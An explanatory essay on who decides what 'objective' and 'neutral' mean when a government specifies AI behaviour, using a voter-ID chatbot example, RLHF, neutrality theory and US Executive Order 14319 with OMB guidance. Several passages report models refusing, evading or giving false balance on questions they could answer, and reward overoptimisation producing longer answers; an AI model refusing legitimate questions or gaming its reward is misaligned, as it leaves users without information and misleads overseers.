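# Who decides what counts as objective or neutral when a government specifies AI behaviour, and how the choice of evaluators shapes the result

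## How a government comes to decide what an AI system says

Some governments now set rules for what AI systems may say. These rules tend to require answers that are objective or neutral, or that keep to values the government has named. In the United States, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Such a rule is a specification, meaning a written statement of how an AI system is to behave, whether in a law, a contract or a developer's own document.

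A word like "neutral" does not by itself determine what an AI system should say. Suppose a federal agency puts a chatbot on its website, and a visitor asks, "Should voters have to show photo ID, and how common is voter impersonation?" The visitor wants a value judgement about ID rules and a fact about how often people vote under someone else's name. The chatbot's answer depends on a series of choices, many of them made by people whom neither the visitor nor the agency has met.

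### How a language model comes by its answers

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow the text so far. Developers first train it on a huge body of human writing, which is called pre-training. After this stage, the model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pre-training, generated George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, generated Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

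That further training is post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Developers show the model examples of questions with good answers; they reward it for correct results on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics; and they tune it to human preferences. No program can check whether voters ought to show ID, so a model's way of handling that question probably owes a good deal to the tuning on preferences. The best-known technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps, which look like this for the voter-ID question:

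1. Raters, whom the developer pays or recruits, compare possible answers. One draft might set out both parties' arguments while another calls ID laws voter suppression. The rater marks the better one by whatever criterion the instructions give, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
2. The developer combines the verdicts if several raters saw the same drafts. When two out of three prefer the first draft, majority rule records a plain win for it. The developer could also keep the two-to-one split.
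3. The developer uses the combined verdicts to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes any piece of text and predicts how highly the raters would score it.
4. The developer trains the language model against that score. The model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step extends raters' influence to questions they never saw, because the reward model scores answers to those questions too. A rater who never read anything about voter ID may still have shaped the chatbot's reply on it, through verdicts on other political topics or on tone. The score also only approximates what people want. Lambert warns that training can optimise too heavily for it and produce side effects, and researchers have documented one such effect, a drift towards longer answers.

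Newer methods change how comparisons are made or used. Direct Preference Optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model (an AI model that scores another model's answers) does the ranking instead of people. In one version, Constitutional AI, the judge model applies written principles that people have chosen. Coyne reports that early studies found AI feedback much cheaper than human feedback and about as good or better on benchmarks. On a disputed political question, the choice is still a human one, but it is made by whoever writes the principles and selects the judge model.

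Raters and judge models are both evaluators, a term that covers anyone or anything whose judgement of outputs counts in training, testing or enforcement. Auditors and government officials can be evaluators too. During training, though, the developer decides nearly everything about the evaluators, including how many raters to hire, what qualifications they need, how to word their instructions, how to check their work and how to combine their ratings. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the model that set the standard recipe for RLHF, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" (quoted in Coyne). They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

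Whoever runs a chatbot can also change its answers without retraining it, by writing a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The prompt can tell the model to give both sides on election law or to decline such questions. A system prompt takes minutes to change, but the model keeps the dispositions it acquired in post-training.

### Buyer, licensor and developer

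A government can stand in three different relations to all this, and its power differs in each.

When a government buys an AI system for its own offices, it controls the system through the contract. Executive Order 14319 makes the US government a buyer in this sense, and in it the Trump administration wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The developer's raters have finished their work by the time a buyer looks at the product. The agency can then test the system, ask for changes, or decline to buy it. The vendor selling the system may not be the company that trained the model.

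Buyers may also have little evidence beyond the seller's claims. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a parliament that chose a product from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based on Anthropic's claim that its Constitutional AI is "value-aligned". The paper also says that research on value alignment rarely tries to define values. If so, a buyer can pay for an aligned system without knowing which values it is aligned with.

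A government acts as a licensor when it sets conditions that a company must meet before offering an AI system to the public, as China's does for chatbots. A company that fails to meet them can't offer its system to the public anywhere in the country, whereas failing a buyer's test would lose it only that customer. Licensing conditions also affect people who have never dealt with a government office.

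Finally, a government can develop its own model. Under the US order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, is to give agency heads factors for deciding whether to apply the Unbiased AI Principles to models their agencies build. A government developer hires the raters, writes their instructions, and has control over training that a buyer lacks. But there is no vendor with a commercial reason to object when an official's idea of neutrality looks partisan.

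These positions can overlap. A vendor that sells one model to agencies and to the public may find it cheaper to change the model for everybody than to maintain two versions. The rule a government sets as a buyer then has some of the effect of a licensing rule, because it also changes the model the public uses.

### The chain of decisions

Six decisions lie between the word "neutral" in a specification and the reply the visitor sees. The table shows who usually makes each decision when a government buys a system, and what form it takes for the voter-ID question.

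| Decision | Usual holder | For the voter-ID question |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | A president, legislature or ministry | Answers must be neutral |
| Who defines its words? | A central office such as OMB, then whoever drafts the tests or the raters' instructions | Does "neutral" mean presenting both sides, or declining to answer? |
| Who picks the questions? | The developer in training; the vendor or agency in testing | Does voter ID come up at all, and in whose wording? |
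| Who judges the answers? | Raters and judge models in training; agency staff or auditors in testing | Is "very rare" an accurate phrase or a slanted one? |
| Who combines the judgements? | The developer's engineers; later, whoever compiles the test results | Does a two-to-one split count as a pass? |
| Who rules on a dispute? | The agency, through its contracting officer | Must the vendor change the answer or lose the contract? |

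A contracting officer is the US official authorised to sign, administer and end a government contract. Under the order, OMB writes the guidance, but each agency puts the terms into its own contracts and adopts its own procedures for checking compliance, so two agencies could interpret the same wording differently.

Most of the steps in deciding what an AI system says happen twice. The developer defines terms, picks questions, gathers judgements and combines them while training the model, usually for a worldwide market rather than a particular government. The agency then repeats some of these steps when it tests the model. The official who wrote the word "neutral" may have the least influence on the system's reply, because a careful definition has no effect on topics the test questions don't cover, and well-chosen questions are wasted if the judges all share one political outlook.

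### What the voter-ID question asks for

The question is a useful test case because its two halves need different treatment and are harder to keep separate than they seem.

The parties disagree openly on the value half. In March 2026 the US Senate debated the SAVE America Act, a Republican bill that would require photo ID to vote and documentary proof of citizenship to register. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, called it "a package of commonsense measures", while Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader, called it "in every sense a voter suppression bill", according to FactCheck.org's *Q&A on the SAVE America Act* (2026). A narrower bill on photo ID alone failed 52 to 46 on August 8, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to Sherman's *Senate rejects bill requiring photo ID to vote* (2026). Thirty-six states already request or require some form of ID at the polls.

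Public opinion doesn't obviously settle what a neutral chatbot should say. KIOS's *A Republican plan to overhaul voting is back* (2026) notes that the Trump administration often cites polling that shows 8 in 10 Americans support the photo-ID and proof-of-citizenship rules. One rater might think an answer that gives opponents equal space misrepresents public opinion. Another might reply that access to the ballot is a right, however many people support the rules.

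The factual half of the question has a reasonably firm answer. Justin Levitt, a law professor, tracked every specific and credible allegation of impersonation at the polls that an ID law could have stopped, whether or not a prosecution followed. Political Wire's *Just 31 Cases of Voter ID Fraud in 14 Years* (2014) quotes his count of about 31 incidents nationwide since 2000, some involving several ballots. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for wider voting access, lists further studies. In one, researchers at Brigham Young University looked for impersonation in parts of Florida, Ohio and Utah and found no cases beyond two already known.

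The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a nonpartisan body that audits the government for Congress, reviewed the research in 2014 and found few instances of in-person fraud. But The Washington Times (2014) reported that GAO's investigators declined to draw a conclusion about the danger, since no central office collects cases and nobody can know how many go unreported. A supporter of ID laws could fairly ask the chatbot to mention this caveat. It would be a mistake to give it as much weight as the counts, though, because the difficulty of detecting impersonation makes the figure less exact without showing that impersonation is common.

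An answer may also bring in facts to help the visitor with the value half of the question, and the choice of figure can tilt the answer toward one side. When Bryan Steil, a Republican congressman, introduced another photo-ID bill in November 2026, *Voter ID Rules Could Change Under New Republican Bill* (cdixon, 2026) cited a University of Maryland estimate that 2.6 million people have no government photo ID. PolitiFact's *Do 1 in 10 Americans lack ID needed under SAVE America Act?* reports a survey from the same university in which just under 9 percent of adult citizens, or 20.8 million people, had no unexpired driver's license. The two figures are compatible, because people without a license may carry a passport or a state ID card. GAO's *Issues Related to State Voter Identification Laws* (2014) reports studies in which 84 to 95 percent of registered voters held the forms of ID examined.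 A chatbot could quote any one of these figures and pass a test that checks only whether each sentence is true, but its choice could greatly change the visitor's sense of how much a photo-ID law would burden voters.

### Being correct and having the right to decide

Someone has to choose among such replies, which raises the question of legitimacy. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. *Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats it as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise authority and power, and applies the idea to municipalities and international agencies as well as states.

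Sociologists often use "legitimacy" in another sense, to mean that people believe a power is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses it this way, and on that account a government could gain legitimacy by persuading the public. Persuasion alone would not give it the right to decide, since people can believe in an authority that has no good claim on them. But Abiri's contrast between legitimacy and alignment applies to both senses. Alignment, he writes, concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, and legitimacy concerns "by what right those objectives are set and enforced".

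Philosophers draw a similar distinction between legitimacy and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls thought that legitimate institutions could be unjust, but that just institutions were always legitimate. Philip Pettit agrees that a legitimate state can be unjust, but he also thinks a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order improperly.

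Whether a chatbot's answer is good is a separate question from whether the people who shaped it had the right to impose it. An engineer at a vendor, alone and unasked, might write an instruction that produces an excellent reply on voter ID, accurate on impersonation and fair to both parties. But nobody gave the engineer the job of deciding how a public agency talks to citizens about elections, and the next instruction might be worse. A legislature could also debate a standard in public and hand it to an agency with proper powers, and the agency's chatbot might still falsely claim that voter impersonation has never happened.

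The factual half of the visitor's question, how many impersonation cases there have been, depends mostly on the evaluators' knowledge, because no vote can change the number. On the other half, whether to require ID, reasonable people still disagree after seeing the evidence, and an expert's verdict carries no special weight. Even for the factual half, someone must decide whether the chatbot answers or declines. Coyne discusses a comparable case, whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has an objective answer, but would still let a representative group of raters choose between answering and refusing, because he thinks a refusal raises a problem of democratic legitimacy.

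## Choosing what objective and neutral are to mean

"Objective" and "neutral" each have several established meanings, and a chatbot's answer can meet one and fail another. If a specification doesn't state which meaning applies, whoever enforces it will decide. R Street, a free-market think tank, criticised the US rules of 2025 for not formally defining "top-down" and "bias", which it said left present and future administrations wide room to interpret them.

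To compare the meanings, take one possible reply to the visitor who asked about voter ID:

> "Voter impersonation is very rare. A law professor found about 31 incidents nationwide between 2000 and 2014. Supporters of photo-ID laws say the laws protect confidence in elections, and opponents say they keep eligible people from voting."

### Four meanings of "objective"

The plainest meaning of "objective" is "true to the facts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* says that, in this sense, a claim is objective only if it correctly describes some part of the world. The sample reply does well by this standard, at least in the count it gives. "Very rare" is a judgement about that count, though a fair one.

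Requiring an AI to be truthful doesn't settle which true things it should include. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1904 that social life is too complex to describe in full, so researchers have to choose what to describe, and their values guide the choice. He still thought that once they had a question, the answer shouldn't depend on who investigated it. A Republican and a Democrat can count voter impersonation cases by the same rules and get the same total, but they may never agree on whether an AI's reply should also mention how many citizens lack a driver's license.

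An answer can also count as objective because a fixed procedure, rather than someone's discretion, produced it. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this mechanical objectivity. The Nixon administration did something similar when it tied social security payments to the consumer price index, so that increases no longer depended on party bargaining. An agency could instruct its chatbot to answer every question about impersonation by quoting GAO's 2014 review. No official could then adjust the answer before an election. But the chatbot would keep quoting the review after better evidence appeared, and whoever picked GAO over the Brennan Center would already have decided most of the answer. Theodore Porter, another historian, argued that such procedures appeal to weak administrators, who lack the standing to defend their experts' judgement and so follow rules the public can inspect.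 An agency that expects accusations of partisanship fits this description well.

Daston's *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* distinguishes mechanical objectivity from aperspectival objectivity, which is freedom from personal quirks. Roughly, a result is aperspectivally objective when a change of observer would make no difference to it. A different rater would still report 31 incidents, but might not call them "very rare". Evaluators can achieve this kind of objectivity while still using their judgement, for instance by pooling many ratings until individual oddities cancel out.

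People can agree on a mistake. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how early temperature researchers came to rely on air thermometers because those agreed with one another best. This made air thermometers reliable, but not necessarily the most accurate. Similarly, raters who share a political outlook will tend to agree with one another whether or not they are right.

The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of how a community works. She calls a method of inquiry objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". Her four conditions are channels for criticism, shared standards for judging it, changes in practice as a result, and equal intellectual authority among qualified practitioners. Suppose the agency publishes the sample reply with its sources, and a supporter of ID laws objects that it omits GAO's caveat about unreported cases. Under Longino's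 conditions, the agency would judge the objection by a standard both sides know and change the reply if the objection held up. Nobody can tell from the reply alone whether the agency works this way, and someone still has to decide who counts as qualified.

Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* criticises "objective" as loaded and unhelpful, and suggests that verifiability and transparency about sources would be easier to put into practice. That seems right, because an agency can check whether a chatbot cites real sources and reports them accurately, and outsiders can check the agency's findings.

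### Five meanings of "neutral"

Most of the theory of neutrality concerns whether the state may favour one conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living) over another. Voter ID is a narrower dispute, but the same definitions apply. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes between the intentions behind a state policy, the policy itself and its expected effects. Philosophers had mostly judged neutrality by the intentions or the effects, and Patten proposes judging it by the policy. His definitions cover the first four meanings below.

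- *Neutrality of aim*: the state violates this when it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote a similar formulation from John Rawls, that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine rather than another.
- *Neutrality of justification*: the state violates this when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception.
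- *Neutrality of treatment*: the state violates this when its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others.
- *Neutrality of effects*: the state violates this when a policy makes some conception more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and no offsetting policy does the same for its rivals.
- *Perceived neutrality*: an answer is neutral if the opposing sides accept it as such. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, build their definition on approval that is both high and evenly spread, because they think neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides.

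Tests of aim and justification excuse too much. Patten's example is a government that takes no view on whether a religion is true but establishes its church because tying the state to the majority's faith will strengthen the state's authority. The policy is plainly not neutral, even though the reason for it is. A developer could similarly tune a chatbot towards the majority party's line because doing so reduces complaints. Tests of aim can also miss accidental slant. Lawfare points out that the US order is aimed at judgements developers "intentionally encode", so a model that absorbed its slant from pre-training data might pass.

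Defining neutrality by effects has the opposite problem, because almost nothing qualifies. Even basic liberties fail, since unpopular ways of life lose members once people are free to leave. An accurate count of impersonation cases also fails if it makes readers less supportive of ID laws. Joseph Raz's definition, as reported in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), is stricter still. It requires a neutral party to help or hinder both sides equally, and to do so because the effect is equal.

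Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives each group. If a town opens a field to any team sport, many softball players may use it while the few cricket players can't form a team. The town has still treated them equally, because both groups have the same right to the field. For a chatbot, equal treatment could mean taking equal care to state each side's best argument and being equally willing to draft a speech for either. But this standard requires a way to measure what each side is given, and there is no obvious way to do that for text. Equal word counts, for example, disadvantage whichever side has the more complicated case.

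Here is how the sample reply fares under all nine meanings.

| Meaning | What an evaluator examines | Verdict on the sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| True to the facts | The sources | The count passes; "very rare" is arguable |
| Fixed procedure | Whether a set rule produced the wording | Fails, unless a rule dictated it |
| Free of personal judgement | Whether other evaluators would accept the same words | The count passes; "very rare" may not |
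| Open to criticism | How the agency handles objections | The reply alone doesn't settle it |
| Neutral aim | The developer's purpose | Passes, unless the developer meant to help a party |
| Neutral justification | The developer's reasons | Passes if the reason was accuracy |
| Neutral treatment | The space and care each side gets | Passes on the last sentence; opening with the count is open to dispute |
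| Neutral effects | Readers' opinions before and after | Probably fails, because the count weakens one argument for the laws |
| Perceived neutrality | Approval on each side | Nobody knows without a survey |

### Four hard cases

The impersonation count is a well-supported fact that favours one party, and a visitor who asks how common impersonation is should get it. Neutrality of effects would require the chatbot to offset it with something that helps the other side. Sometimes a relevant fact can do this, such as GAO's figures on how many registered voters already hold ID. When no such fact exists, the chatbot would have to pad its answer or exaggerate. Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to include worse information.

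Stray and colleagues avoid much of this by limiting their definition to disputes over values. They ask whether people favour carbon taxes, and leave out whether the climate is changing. A specification could sensibly draw the same line, but someone has to decide which questions are about values, and the parties will fight over those decisions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, defines neutrality in eight parts, inspired by Wikipedia's own rule. One part is to avoid stating "seriously contested assertions as facts". If loud objection is enough to make an assertion "seriously contested", a party can get any inconvenient fact treated as an opinion by objecting loudly to it.

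Whether voters should have to show ID is a question of value. A fixed procedure could answer it by citing polls, but that would take the majority's side. Equal treatment means giving the case for each side. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which bases its editorial standards on interviews with senior experts, requires a balanced presentation without steering for questions like this. If the user asks for a persuasive speech for photo ID, a chatbot that writes one is still neutral under these standards, because it is faithfully doing what the user asked. The evaluator then has to check whether the chatbot writes an equally good speech against photo ID when asked.

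Now suppose the visitor follows up with "How many illegal immigrants vote?" Another visitor might write "undocumented". Both words refer to the same people, so neither is more accurate, but "illegal" draws attention to lawbreaking and "undocumented" to missing papers. If the chatbot copies each visitor's word, it treats visitors alike, yet an evaluator who sees only one of the conversations may mark it as slanted. If it uses the wording of the relevant statute, the legislature has made the choice. A longer phrase such as "people living in the country without legal permission" may irritate fewer readers. Perceived neutrality is probably the most useful meaning here, since an agency can ask people on both sides whether a phrase seems neutral to them.

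Refusing to answer may not be neutral, even though it looks like the safest choice. Raz took an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to step into a quarrel, and he knows that the older and stronger child will win if he stays out. Staying out gives both children the same help, which is none, but the weaker child won't see it as neutral. Raz concluded that neutral conduct can be unfair. In the voter-ID case, a visitor who has heard that impersonation is widespread and asks about it will go on believing it if the AI refuses to answer.

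Evaluators will therefore score refusals differently. Stray and colleagues observe that an unslanted refusal can still fail to maximise approval. Under the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, refusing to engage with a perspective the user asked for is not neutral. Fisher and colleagues add that a pattern of refusals can be biased even if each one looks harmless, because a model might decline one party's requests more often than the other's.

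### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues, Raz and Iwasa each give part of an argument that no answer can be fully neutral. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Every answer selects. It leaves out nearly everything true that the chatbot could have mentioned.
2. Every answer frames what it includes, through its wording and order.
3. Silence is no escape, because it tends to favour the stronger side.
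4. To call a selection, a framing or a silence even-handed, an evaluator must compare it with a baseline, some answer or state of affairs that favours nobody.
5. Opposing sides start from different baselines, and there are no rational grounds for preferring one.
6. So an answer can be neutral only relative to a baseline that some people have reason to reject.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is often true, though silence on a question nobody much cares about probably favours no one. The argument depends mostly on the baseline. Iwasa illustrates the difficulty with Raz's example of Uruguay during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have supplied something that only one of them lacked. If withholding help counts as hindrance, Uruguay had to start supplying that country to stay neutral, even though doing so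 would have broken its neutrality in the ordinary sense of the word.

What counts as neutral on voter ID also depends on the starting point. An opponent of ID laws may start from a voter who turns up and votes, so that any document requirement is a burden that needs justifying. A supporter may start from current practice, since most states already have some ID rule. Choosing a position between the two doesn't help much because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, a moderate position is also political.

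Iwasa illustrates the point with an example in which people want different amounts of a measurable good, and the state is neutral if it supplies an amount equally far from what each person wants. If A wants −4 and B wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. If C then arrives and wants 1, only C gets the desired amount, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what A, B and C want. Those distances are nearly equal only as a ratio, because the gap between the largest and smallest grows from 5 to 10, and nobody wants 1,000. A chatbot that is equally useless to everyone is neutral in roughly this way. The example depends on defining neutrality as equal distance, however, and a chatbot can give three parties equal space without being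 equally far from their positions.

Fisher and colleagues also argue on technical grounds that training data and raters introduce political leanings into a model, and that even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted reply because its output varies by chance. This argument is about current methods, and better methods could weaken it.

Another objection is that neutrality can't be defended neutrally. Fisher and colleagues note that neutrality already involves valuing tolerance and civility, and Iwasa quotes Michael Perry's claim that any argument for neutral politics favours one idea of politics over others. Patten answers this objection well by treating neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt for reasons that make no claim to be neutral. A country that stays out of a war between two neighbours to keep a third as a friend is still neutral. Patten's own reason for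 neutrality is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. This gives the state a weighty reason to be neutral, but other considerations can outweigh it, and it doesn't extend to views that would deny others the same opportunity.

No government can certify an answer as neutral from every standpoint, and an official who claims to have done so has probably overlooked a baseline. But it doesn't follow that facts such as the number of impersonation cases depend on standpoint, or that all answers are equally slanted. A chatbot that volunteers the opinion that ID laws are racist is further from neutral than the sample reply on nearly any baseline the two parties would propose. Lawfare similarly distinguishes "strong" neutrality, a view from nowhere that no model can have, from "weak" neutrality, which means not taking firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues.

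### Settling for an approximation

Fisher and colleagues accept that full neutrality cannot be achieved and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system, and one to all the AI systems in use. The examples below apply them to voter ID.

| Approximation | What it would mean for voter ID | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss it | The visitor learns nothing |
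| Avoidance | It says that states set their own ID rules | It may confuse or frustrate the visitor |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A label doesn't remove the influence |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer whoever asks | A consistent slant passes |
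| Reflective neutrality | It matches the visitor's own politics | It may entrench what people already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among systems with different leanings | Visitors may meet contradictory answers |

Some of these have short formal definitions. Uniform neutrality, for instance, is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x the question, and K and L two sets of information about the user. Fisher and colleagues compare the eight on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. Refusal does well on safety, clarity and fairness, and reasonable pluralism on usefulness, fairness and control. A government buyer has fewer options than the table suggests. Neutrality through diversity does little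 for someone using an agency's website, which has one chatbot, and few taxpayers would want it to tell each visitor what they already believe.

Fisher and colleagues defend approximating neutrality by quoting Raz's remark that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Iwasa reads Raz as holding that the state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it. The two positions can be reconciled, because "closer to neutral" has a fairly definite meaning once somebody picks a baseline, but no clear meaning before then. Approximation therefore works only after a baseline has been chosen, and the impossibility argument is about that choice.

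### Whether value claims can be true

A rule that requires both truth and neutrality raises the old philosophical question of whether a statement such as "voters should have to show photo ID" can be true at all.

Moral realists think some value claims are true regardless of how anyone feels about them, as claims about the number of impersonation cases can be. If so, the requirements of truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict. Suppose ID laws really are unjust, and the developer has good reason to think so. To be truth-seeking, the chatbot would have to tell the visitor that the laws are unjust, but doing so would violate neutrality.

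A realist could reply that nobody knows the answer well enough for a chatbot to assert it, in which case honesty also requires admitting doubt. The realist could instead limit where neutrality applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a principle that the state should be neutral only between ideals that reason can't rank as better or worse. Under this principle, a chatbot wouldn't have to balance slavery against its abolition. It would have to balance the two positions on voter ID only if reason can't rank them, and someone has to make that judgement too.

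Respect for persons can also be a reason for the state to keep quiet about a truth it knows. On the entry's account, the state might respect people's ability to reason, by openly giving them its grounds for the sound view, or it might respect the views they have reached by reasonable thought, mistaken or not, when those views are part of their identity. Respect for people's views supports a neutral chatbot, at least on matters central to their identity, but respect for their reasoning doesn't obviously do so, since a chatbot could argue for a conclusion and leave the visitor free to reject it.

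Expressivists deny that value claims describe facts. To say that voters should show ID is, roughly, to express support for the requirement. For an early expressivist such as A. J. Ayer, the claim is neither true nor false, so a truth requirement does not apply to it and the conflict disappears. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn allow people to call value claims true, but hold that this adds little to making the claim. An official who enforced "truth" on the value half of the question would then be enforcing his own commitments.

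A government can avoid taking a side on whether values are only opinions by writing the rule as a rule of conduct. The chatbot must get the facts right, attribute value judgements to the people who hold them, and endorse neither side on the policies the rule covers. "Senator Thune calls the bill commonsense" is a factual report either way. The government would lose this neutrality if it defended the rule by saying that values are only opinions, because many religious citizens and many philosophers disagree. It still takes a side by ranking restraint above advocacy. Someone also has to decide which disputes the rule covers, since few people would want a public chatbot to be balanced on whether women should vote.

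Some phrases also mix fact and value. When Senator Schumer calls a bill "voter suppression", he implies that it would keep eligible people from voting and that this would be wrong. Evidence can bear on the first claim, so a rater who labels the whole phrase an opinion will miss the part that the chatbot could have checked.

### How a bad definition shows itself

If evaluators reward balance everywhere, they are likely to get false balance, in which a weak position is given the same standing as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues found something like it when they tested several models in early 2025. They wrote questions from 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and expected direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints in 68.8 percent of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent, while GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6 percent. Developers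 have since replaced both models. The percentages are also rough, because GPT-4o labelled the answers and a check by two people on small samples reached only 75 percent agreement. The researchers had decided beforehand that human rights need no balancing, and an evaluator who assumed otherwise could score the same answers as good behaviour.

An answer on voter ID might create false balance by saying "the evidence on impersonation is mixed", which gives GAO's caveat about unreported cases as much weight as the counts themselves. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* sets a useful standard for such sentences: a claim of "nuance" must rest on content that really is complex, and must not serve as cover for a one-sided answer.

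A developer should expect evasive answers from a test that penalises only slant, since an empty answer gives an evaluator little to object to. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve students aged 5 to 18. An evasive answer can also be slanted. If the model replies that schools currently get 30 percent, the user may take this as an endorsement of the figure. An evaluator can catch most evasions by asking whether the user now knows more about what they asked.

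It is much harder to notice when one side's baseline is being treated as neutral. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models pass on political information, including the positions of German parties. The models scored near the maximum for impartiality overall, but did worst on a sub-question about whether they had flattened the intensity and distinctiveness of political language. The AfD, a far-right party, was the strongest outlier when the models saw the real party labels. Removing the labels improved its scores the most and made the least difference for the centre-left SPD. The paper attributes this to the models' implicit neutral register, which is close to how the SPD already speaks, so parties further from it lose more of their rhetoric.

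Strong rhetoric probably loses more in any paraphrase, which could explain part of the gap, but not why hiding the party's name helped. Evaluators may see nothing wrong with the output if its register sounds normal to them. They are more likely to find the problem if they swap the party names on the same text or ask AfD voters whether they recognise their position in the summary.

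## Writing the requirement: the United States rules of 2025 and 2026

US officials wrote the neutrality requirement at least seven times between July 2025 and October 2026, and the wording changed almost every time. Each drafter settled some points and left others to whoever wrote or enforced the next text.

### The executive order

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets out the two Unbiased AI Principles in four sentences. Under truth-seeking, a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological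 judgements in a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is the only dogma named in the order. The Trump administration uses DEI in AI to mean distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that distorts facts would fail the truth-seeking requirement anyway. The concepts are harder to judge because scholars both use and dispute them. Suppose the visitor asks the agency's chatbot whether photo-ID laws burden Black voters more than white voters, and the chatbot mentions that some researchers blame systemic racism for a gap. One official could call this accurate reporting and another could call it incorporating a forbidden concept,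 and the order contains no test for deciding who is right.

The administration justified its choice of example with three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These faults differ (a factual error, unequal treatment and a strange value judgement), and a developer can't tell from a rule against "DEI" which of them to test for. The first two also concern images, although the order's binding rule covers only models that generate language.

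The exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. The words "prompted by" protect a chatbot that writes a speech supporting photo ID because the user asked for one. "Readily accessible" seems to let a developer build in a judgement as long as users can easily find out about it. The order directed OMB to let vendors comply in this way, by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor that discloses a partisan system prompt might therefore satisfy the ban on encoding such judgements, though presumably not the ban on manipulating answers in favour of a dogma.

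The administration left most of the remaining work to OMB, giving it 120 days to write guidance and telling it to "avoid over-prescription". Neither OMB nor the agencies had to define what counted as dogma or write a test.

### The budget office's memorandum

OMB issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI". The order still contains the phrase, so an official can still rely on it. But an agency that copies its contract language from the memorandum will forbid "ideological dogmas" without giving an example, which looks less partisan but is also vaguer.

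The memorandum applies to any language model that an agency buys, with some exceptions. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Models that agencies get under free open-source licences are also exempt, although agencies should still check them before use. The memorandum doesn't cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration.

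Vought's main addition was a list of documents. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out proper and improper uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as the training process, known risks and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

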